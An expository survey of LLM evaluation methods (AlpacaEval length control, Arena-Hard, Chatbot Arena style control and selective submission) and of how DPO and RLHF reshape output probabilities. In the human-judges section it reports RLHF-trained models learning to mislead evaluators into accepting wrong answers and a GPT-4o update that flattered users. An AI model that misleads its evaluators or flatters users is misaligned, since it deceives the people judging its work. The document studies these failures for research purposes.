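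Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark with 500 prompts, has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the procedure. The judge, by default a version of GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to the prompt, then reads the two responses, reasons step by step and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. The opponent is an early version of GPT-4, and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the 1,000 verdicts on each model into a score. Using both orders doubles the number of comparisons but shows which prompts produce conflicting verdicts.

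A judge that returns a single verdict also hides disagreement among people. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people would prefer the model's response. A judge that always picks the majority's choice would give the model a win rate of 100%, which is 40 points higher than the roughly 60% it would get from a random sample of people.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models to estimate the share of people who would prefer each response. In their best-performing method, the judge saw one label for each of 50,000 pairs and received more reward the closer its estimated probability was to the label. With Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error of the estimated shares was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best untrained method. Across their experiments, training also made judges 7% to 81% more consistent when the two responses swapped places. The training labels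 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned a simulated population's preferences. On a separate set of human annotations, the trained Gemma model agreed with people 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

### Length control, step by step

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and a developer can exploit this with one line in the prompt. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard responses. The model's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was instructed to be concise and 64.3% when it was instructed to give as much detail as possible.

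The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(d_x / s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent. The second term is the effect of length, where $d_x$ is the model's response length minus the opponent's on prompt $x$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh flattens out, a response that is longer by five standard deviations gets hardly more credit than one that is longer by two. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for the opponent, and $\psi$ measures how much that matters for this model.

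The calculation has three steps.

1. Fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with $\psi$ fixed at 1, to estimate $\gamma_x$ for each prompt.
2. Keep those values and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately. Because every model has its own fit, adding a new one leaves the existing scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the probability of winning on each prompt and take the average.

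Suppose the fit gives a model $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 1$ and $\psi = 0.5$, and two prompts have $\gamma_x$ equal to 1 and −1. On both prompts, the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length adds about 0.76 inside $\sigma$ on each prompt.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the length term | 70% | 47% | 58% |
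| Length term set to zero | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The model appears to beat its opponent, but according to the regression it would lose most comparisons if both models' responses were the same length. Like an unadjusted win rate, the adjusted figure is 50% for a model against itself, and swapping the two models turns 41% into 59%.

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% down to 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, GPT-4-0613, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A DPO-tuned version of Mistral with responses more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. This pattern is consistent with the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer responses.

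A regression of this kind lets a developer cheat in a new way, by cutting a model's bad responses to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to brevity. In a test on GPT-4 responses, this raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. AlpacaEval therefore penalises large values of $\phi$ in the fit, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw 3.7%.

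A model's win rate can also change when the prompt asks for a longer or shorter answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the requested length for a single tuned Llama model, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* distinguishes a response's desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, from the amount of information it contains, which does depend on length. A regression on character counts can't distinguish useful information from padding, so it discounts both.

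Length control can also reverse a comparison. In experiments by Tsai and colleagues, the SFT version's raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 was about 9 points higher than the DPO version's, but after length control the DPO version led by 66.4% to 50.9%. The two versions' responses had similar average lengths, 2,417 and 2,173 characters, so a simple preference for longer text can't explain a swing of nearly 25 points. Because the length coefficient is fitted separately for each model, it can also reflect other patterns. For example, if a model writes longer responses mainly on prompts that are hard for it, the regression attributes some of its losses on those prompts to length. When raw and length-controlled win rates disagree this much, neither is enough to establish which model is better.

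AlpacaEval prints a standard error beside the length-controlled win rate. This error never exceeded 0.26 points in these experiments, but Tsai and colleagues explain that it reflects only the fit of the regression. The sampling error from using 805 prompts is several times larger.

### Style and substance

Length is one of several superficial features that can sway a judge. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges are more easily swayed by such features when they compare two responses side by side. It used two datasets with human verdicts. The first, from MT-Bench, contained ordinary responses. The second contained 319 pairs in which one response followed the instruction and the other looked good but did not follow it.

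On the ordinary responses, side-by-side comparison worked better. GPT-4o matched the human verdict 69% of the time when it compared both responses directly, and 52% when it scored each one separately. These rates are below the 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4, partly because the judges here also had to predict ties. On the deceptive pairs, separate scoring worked better. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 52% of pairs with separate scoring but on no more than 36% with direct comparison, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o was right on 88% with separate scoring and 83% to 86% with direct comparison.

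Jeong and colleagues then read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse response but chosen it anyway. They also had judges analyse each response alone before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the deceptive pairs to 54% but made little difference to GPT-4o's.

Feuer and colleagues studied how much weight judges give to different qualities. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge scored completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, the models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. The average correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, since a judge's overall view of a response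 may have influenced its style score.

Their second experiment is better evidence of cause, because they altered their best model's responses and had a judge evaluate them again. The table shows how much of the model's original score each change removed.

| Change to the responses | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
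| Rewritten in a sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A false statement lowered the model's score far less than a sarcastic tone did. The two changes differ in size, however, because the sarcastic version alters every sentence and the false version alters only one fact. Feuer and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge to save money, and a stronger judge might catch more errors.

SOS-Bench was built to check whether judges' preferences match measured quality. It combines 19 existing benchmarks covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items that all have known answers. The paper that introduced it compared three SFT models before and after DPO, using the UltraFeedback preference dataset for all three.

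| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Arena-Hard score rose every time, and more than doubled for two of the models, while world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The changes in instruction following are too small to count, since each of those scores has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences do not correlate with measured safety, knowledge or instruction following. Their conclusion is too strong for safety, because the Magpie model had the largest gains in both Arena-Hard score and safety. The results do show that a large rise in win rate can accompany a loss of knowledge.

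They also compared published leaderboards for eight leading models. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

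Other researchers have shown that a model can win automatic benchmarks by giving the same response to every prompt. Tsai and colleagues therefore treat high win rates, including their own, as evidence of one judge's preference rather than of general quality.

### Prompts

AlpacaEval's prompts are relatively simple English instructions, chosen to represent what visitors typed into a web demonstration of the Alpaca model. Like any prompt set, they give little weight to skills that users rarely request. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with questions from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the order of the models hardly changed. The choice of opponent and the wording of the judge's instructions mattered more. The stable ranking could mean that the better models are better on every subject, or that the judge responds to features such as style, which stay the same from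 one subject to the next.

Training on similar prompts has a much larger effect. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. The paper describes the gain as overfitting. A model that learns what Arena users ask for may also serve those users better, but its win rate on Arena-Hard can't show whether it serves anyone else better.

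Access to Chatbot Arena data was uneven. Researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers had received a combined 29.7%.

### Human judges

Human judges have the same problem as model judges, because they also judge what they can see. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. RLHF made the models more convincing on both tasks but no more accurate. People's false positive rate, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. A win rate based on these people's judgments could therefore rise without any gain in accuracy. More time, or a set of test cases for each program,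 would have helped them catch some of the errors.

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their views and feelings too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it writes that its offline evaluations had looked good. Its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, also suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results.

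The likely cause, according to the account, was an added training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the A/B tests were unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behavioural problems like this, even when A/B tests look good.

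The operators of Chatbot Arena have tried to correct their voters' tastes statistically. Arena, as the platform now calls itself, cites studies suggesting that people may favour "pretty" and more detailed responses. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site at the time, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the style of the two responses to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + w \cdot z\big).$$

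Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' ratings, and $z$ lists the differences between the responses in length, number of headers and number of bulleted or numbered lists. The fit estimates the weights $w$ together with the ratings. If voters tend to choose the longer response when two models are otherwise equal, length gets a positive weight, and the fit removes that advantage from the ratings of models that write more.

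Style control has the same weakness as length control. Some questions are best answered with a list, but the regression adjusts for helpful and decorative lists in the same way. LMSYS acknowledges that it is partly a matter of interpretation which features are confounders, meaning features that should not influence the rating. Style control also doesn't correct for false statements in fluent prose, since none of the style features measures accuracy.

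### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

Ratings can also mislead when developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and release only the best. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

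Picking the version with the highest score inflates the reported score even when all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, so a developer could gain about 3 percentage points of apparent win rate from luck. If the versions really differ, the best score also reflects better quality, and choosing that version is ordinary product development. Publishing a score based only on votes cast after the choice would remove the gain from luck and keep the real improvement.

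Arena disputed several of the claims. It said that any developer may submit as many public and private versions as it likes, as long as the platform has capacity, and that larger companies naturally submit more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had also reported that identical copies of a model received different scores. Arena said the scores, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, were within the expected noise of each other. Arena is right about those two scores, but noise of that size lets a developer get a higher score by submitting many versions and keeping the best. An equal right to submit doesn't solve this, because a small developer has fewer versions to test.

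The researchers also made criticisms that don't depend on private testing. They found that the platform had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Open models made up 64% of these removals. A Bradley-Terry fit can compare models that were never paired by using opponents they share, but the comparison becomes unreliable when the mix of prompts changes and the retired models are no longer tested on the new ones.

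*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time. It also called for fair rules on removing models and choosing which to show. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and promised improvements. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) had started a public log of changes to its methods, and its policy limited the leaderboard to models that are generally available. This limit makes it harder to earn a rating with a version the public never gets, but it doesn't show how many versions a developer tried first.

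### The benchmarks in 2026

AlpacaEval's standard opponent dates from November 2023, and its age now makes the benchmark less sensitive to differences between models. Suppose two current models beat that opponent on 95% and 97% of the prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second would beat the first in 63% of direct comparisons. With 805 prompts and no ties, the 2-point gap is only about two standard errors if the results are independent, while a direct win rate of 63% would be more than seven standard errors from 50%. A stronger opponent restores the sensitivity, but the new scores aren't comparable with older ones, and the published correlation of 0.98 doesn't carry over to them.

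Arena-Hard's second version, released in April 2025, uses new prompts and newer judges. Chatbot Arena avoids relying on an outdated opponent by continually adding models and collecting new votes. Its ratings therefore depend on a changing set of voters, prompts and competitors, so a model's rating from 2024 is not directly comparable with one from 2026.

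## What DPO does to the probabilities of responses

Preference tuning raises a model's win rate by moving probability from responses that raters like less to responses they like more. It also changes the distribution in ways that a win rate doesn't measure. The objective that RLHF and DPO share sharpens the distribution, so the model becomes nearly certain to produce a response that only a modest majority of raters prefer. The DPO loss also has the side effect of suppression, in which training lowers the probability of rejected responses and often that of chosen responses too. When both fall, probability moves to text outside the training pairs.

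### The optimum of the objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The best possible model has the same form as the optimum for a win rate with a KL penalty, with the reward in place of each response's rate of winning:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

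To prove this, solve the second equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*].$$

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

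In the ratio of two responses' probabilities, $Z$ cancels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, then $e^{r(y_1) - r(y_2)} = p/(1-p)$. The odds at the optimum are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this formula holds for both RLHF and DPO, provided that the training data contain the true shares of raters.

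Suppose raters prefer one response to another 60% of the time, so the preference odds are 1.5. The table shows the preferred response's share of the two responses' combined probability at the optimum, first when the reference model produces both equally often and then when it produces the preferred one 1% of the time.

| Beta | Equally likely at the start | Preferred response starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
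| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With equal starting probabilities and a beta of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a beta of 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of beta as 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to powers between 10 and 100. In its example, 80% of people prefer one response, and a model with a beta of 0.1 produces that response 99.9999% of the time.

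Betas are comparable only between losses that scale log-probabilities in the same way. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) uses a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens, so a beta of 5 on 200-token responses has the same effect as a beta of 0.025 in the original loss.

The win rate hardly reflects the difference between giving the preferred response 60% of the time and 98% of the time. Against a reference model that gives each response half the time, with identical responses counted as ties, the tuned model's win rate is 51% at a beta of 1 and 54.8% at 0.1. The effective number of outputs, calculated here from the chance that two draws match, falls from 1.92 to 1.03. A developer who looks only at the win rate sees a gain of almost 4 points but not the loss of diversity.

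A user who samples repeatedly does get worse results. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem that only coordinate geometry can solve, although 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use another approach. If the tuned model kept the 60-to-40 split, the chance that at least one of ten attempts used coordinate geometry would be 99%. With the split at 98.3 to 1.7, that chance is 16%.

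Sharpening can also be useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, since amplifying the majority then works like taking a vote. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic preference data they used, and that much of this was probably random error. But the objective applies the same exponent to error and to real differences of taste, because either can produce the same 60-to-40 split.

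### Preference collapse and the reference model

In the right-hand column of the table, the distortion comes mostly from the reference model. At a beta of 1, a response that most raters prefer appears only 1.5% of the time because it started at 1%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this inherited bias in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically disregards a minority's preference. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent this bias, because the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds the reward implies.

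Such lopsided starting points are common. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and compared their probabilities under the reference model. With both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is a likely reason, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. A long response can therefore be millions of times less probable than a short one without being any worse. It is also hard to interpret the measurement as a bias between opinions, because one opinion can appear in many long responses whose small probabilities add up.

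For responses that are plausible under the reference model, their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They measured how far each tuned model's preference between two responses was from the reward model's. The gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A smaller gap did not always bring more variety. In one Llama comparison at a beta of 0.1, the gap fell from 1.53 to 1.33 while entropy barely changed (0.90 compared with 0.92).

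Slocum and colleagues instead give separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. The penalty equals a cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives responses that the reference model finds improbable, minus the model's own entropy. Standard training weights both parts by beta, so a developer who lowers beta to let the model learn more from the preferences also weakens the incentive for variety. If entropy has its own weight $\alpha$, the optimal probability of response $y$ in a pair is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. When the reference model gives both responses equal probability and 60% of raters prefer one, setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives that response a probability of 60%, whatever the value of beta. They got their best results with $\alpha$ between beta and 1, because quality declined when they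 increased variety too much.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask when the optimum gives every high-reward response a high probability. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few kinds of response. They show that two responses with different rewards and different starting probabilities are equally likely at only one value of beta:

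$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

For the pair in the right-hand column, this value is about 0.088. When beta is well above it, the model nearly always gives the response that was common at the start, and when beta is well below it, the model nearly always gives the one that raters prefer. The model gives both regularly only when beta is close to this value. In a small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the favoured response would change at a beta of 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

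When two responses have equal rewards, beta has no effect on their relative odds. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings specify a concentrated target "by construction", so even a perfect optimiser would produce a narrow model.

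### Why full support does not preserve variety

The exponential in the optimum is never zero, so every response that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be too small to matter, so this property does not prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as proof, though the paper is correct that the optimum is unique and gives every response a probability above zero.

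In the 60-to-40 example with equal starting probabilities and a beta of 0.01, the less popular response has a probability of about 1 in $4 \times 10^{17}$. Someone who sampled a million responses per second would wait about 13,000 years on average to see it. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case, where a reward difference of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001 make one response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

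A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones. As beta approaches zero, the ideal target keeps all the variety the base model had among valid responses. If the network can't represent this target, training has to produce a different distribution. Suppose one available model is varied, with 98% valid responses and a KL divergence of 1 from the base model, and another is narrow, with 100% valid responses and a divergence of 5. The narrow model scores higher on the objective whenever beta is below 0.005, because its gain of 0.02 in reward then outweighs its extra penalty of 4 times beta. The paper presents this mechanism as a qualitative prediction.

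### How close training comes to the optimum

Training does not reliably reach the optimum, and the path it takes can further reduce variety. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute this loss to maximising average reward itself. They show that, without a penalty, each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common one's lead grows even though both have the same reward.

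In Sinha and colleagues' account, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, while Slocum and colleagues say the penalty causes it. Sinha and colleagues describe how a model changes during training without the penalty, and Slocum and colleagues describe where a model trained with it would end up. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, so the feedback loop between how often an outcome is sampled and how it is updated doesn't arise in the same way.

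The penalty a program applies can also differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined common ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples. Several push the model in the wrong direction on average. Another, an estimate of the log-ratio placed directly in the loss, exerts no push on average, so using it in effect sets beta to zero.

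DPO runs stop far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues used the odds formula to calculate how often an ideally trained model would give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The median ideal accuracy ranged from 93% to 99% across four public preference-tuned models. Their actual ranking accuracy was 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. The closed-form optimum therefore shows that DPO pushes models to concentrate probability, but it does not predict how concentrated a particular DPO model will be.

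### Typicality bias

Preference data can also cause narrowing, in addition to the differences in reward and imbalances in the reference model described so far. Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text over unusual text of the same quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises evidence that annotators tended to prefer the response to which a base model gave the higher probability, even when the two responses were equally correct.

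A simple model shows the effect on the optimum. Let a response's reward be its quality $u(y)$ plus a bonus $b \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for familiarity, with the reference model standing in for the base model. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1 + b/\beta}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. Without the bias, these shares stay the same at every beta. If $b$ is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the more familiar response rises from 60% to 92%. A perfectly fitted reward model would not prevent this, because it reproduces the bonus along with everything else that raters like.

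More preference data doesn't help either. Skobelev and colleagues contrast this with SFT, which trains a model to match the distribution of the example responses. They find that SFT on a limited sample can leave the model with too little or too much variety, and that more data brings it closer to that distribution in both cases.

Even when responses are matched on correctness, raters may prefer the more probable text because it is clearer or better organised. Under the formula, the loss of variety is the same whether the preference reflects real quality or a bias, but if it is only a bias, the loss brings no gain in quality.

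### How the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's. Halving both probabilities therefore leaves the loss unchanged, while halving the chosen response's probability and quartering the rejected one's lowers it.

The table follows one prompt through two steps of a constructed example, with beta at 0.1. The chosen response beats the opponent 60% of the time, the rejected response wins 40% of the time, and all other responses win 35% of the time.

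| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 | 41% |
| After step 1 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.640 | 39% |
| After step 2 | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 0.517 | 36% |

The loss falls at each step because the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one. The probability they lose goes to responses outside the pair, which are worse in this example. If those responses beat the opponent 70% of the time instead, the same two steps would raise the win rate from 62% to 69%. The loss would be the same, since it doesn't depend on where the probability goes.

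Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), they show that it can be catastrophic, moving probability from chosen responses to ones with the opposite meaning. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse. They attribute this to chosen and rejected responses that were too similar. If both are refusals in slightly different words, the network represents them in nearly the same way, so an update that makes the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. The probability that both refusals lose can then go to responses that comply with the request. The researchers scored pairs based on the similarity of these internal representations, and removing the pairs with high scores prevented the failure.

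Displacement is common but not inevitable, although some researchers have argued otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) relates an argument for inevitability that starts from the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ over responses drawn from the reference model. This average equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If developers first train the SFT model on the chosen responses and it fits their distribution perfectly, those responses are typical draws from the reference model. Any change to the model must then lower their average log-probability. But if the chosen and rejected responses both come from the reference model, the limit applies to the two groups together, so the chosen responses can gain as long as the rejected ones lose at least as much.

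### The squeezing effect

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, which is called likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland identified the squeezing effect in 2024, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response tends to move probability to whichever response was already the most likely.

The cause lies in how a network turns scores into probabilities. It gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score. A training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a token $l$ changes the logits $z$ as follows:

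$$z_l \to z_l - \eta(1 - \pi_l), \qquad z_k \to z_k + \eta\,\pi_k \quad \text{for every other token } k.$$

The logit of each other token rises in proportion to the probability the token already has. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%, so most of the first token's gain comes from the second and third tokens rather than from the one the step pushed down.

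In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response can offset this. If the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, the two pushes cancel for every other token, and the chosen token gains probability. But once the two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, and nothing within the rejected response offsets the downward push. The same parameters produce both responses, so the effect can spread to the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland demonstrated squeezing for single tokens, as Yuan points out, and extending it to whole responses is partly an assumption.

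*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, finds that squeezing arises when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a low probability. The logit formula is consistent with this, because the push on a token with 1% probability is 0.99 times the step size, compared with 0.3 times for a token with 70% probability. Training on such a pair brings little benefit but can still disturb the probabilities of other responses.

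*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one effect and traces both to the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses. Distinguishing the two is still useful for choosing data. In Razin and colleagues' account, the main risk comes from pairs whose responses are similar, while in the study of image models it comes from easy negatives, which are often very different from the chosen response. Removing only the most similar pairs would therefore leave the easy negatives in place.

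Yuan measured how much of the growth in the reward margin comes from lowering the probability of rejected responses. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 synthetic pairs, with an added SFT term to hold up the probability of the chosen responses. More than 96% of the growth came from the rejected responses, while the probability of the chosen ones ended close to where it started. Measured during training, which used compressed weights, the probability of rejected text fell by a factor of about 1.2 million per token. A more precise measurement gave a margin less than half as large, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 400. The synthetic pairs were easy to tell apart, so the rejected responses may account for a smaller share of the growth with human preferences.

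### IPO's bound on the margin

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. Most datasets record only one verdict per pair, so each verdict looks like a unanimous preference, for which the odds formula gives an infinite ratio at any beta. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's choice as a unanimous preference, but a DPO run on such data has no other information about the pair.

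Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to remove this incentive. It replaces the logistic function with a squared error around a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\left(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

As in the DPO loss, $\rho$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. At a beta of 0.1, the target is 5, so training stops increasing the difference once the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Increasing it further raises the loss.

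The bound also reduces sharpening. When many verdicts on a pair split 60 to 40, the squared error is smallest at a difference of $(0.6 - 0.4) \times 5 = 1$. If the two responses started with equal probabilities, the preferred one then gets 73% of their combined probability, compared with 98% under DPO at the same beta.

IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss also depends only on a difference. In the two-step example, the difference rises from 0 to 1.1 and then to 3.9, both below the target of 5. The IPO loss therefore falls at both steps, even though the probability of the chosen response drops from 20% to 5%.

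### Loss and win rate

Zhang and Ranganath define an objective as having win rate-correspondence if every improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. For objectives with a KL penalty, they define a weaker version, which requires each improvement to either raise the win rate or reduce divergence from the reference model. The two-step example shows that DPO lacks both versions, because the loss improves while the win rate falls and the model moves away from the reference model.

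Training on fresh samples from the current model, instead of a fixed dataset, would solve only part of the problem, because the loss measures how well the model's probabilities predict the raters' verdicts, and predicting them well does not guarantee a high win rate.

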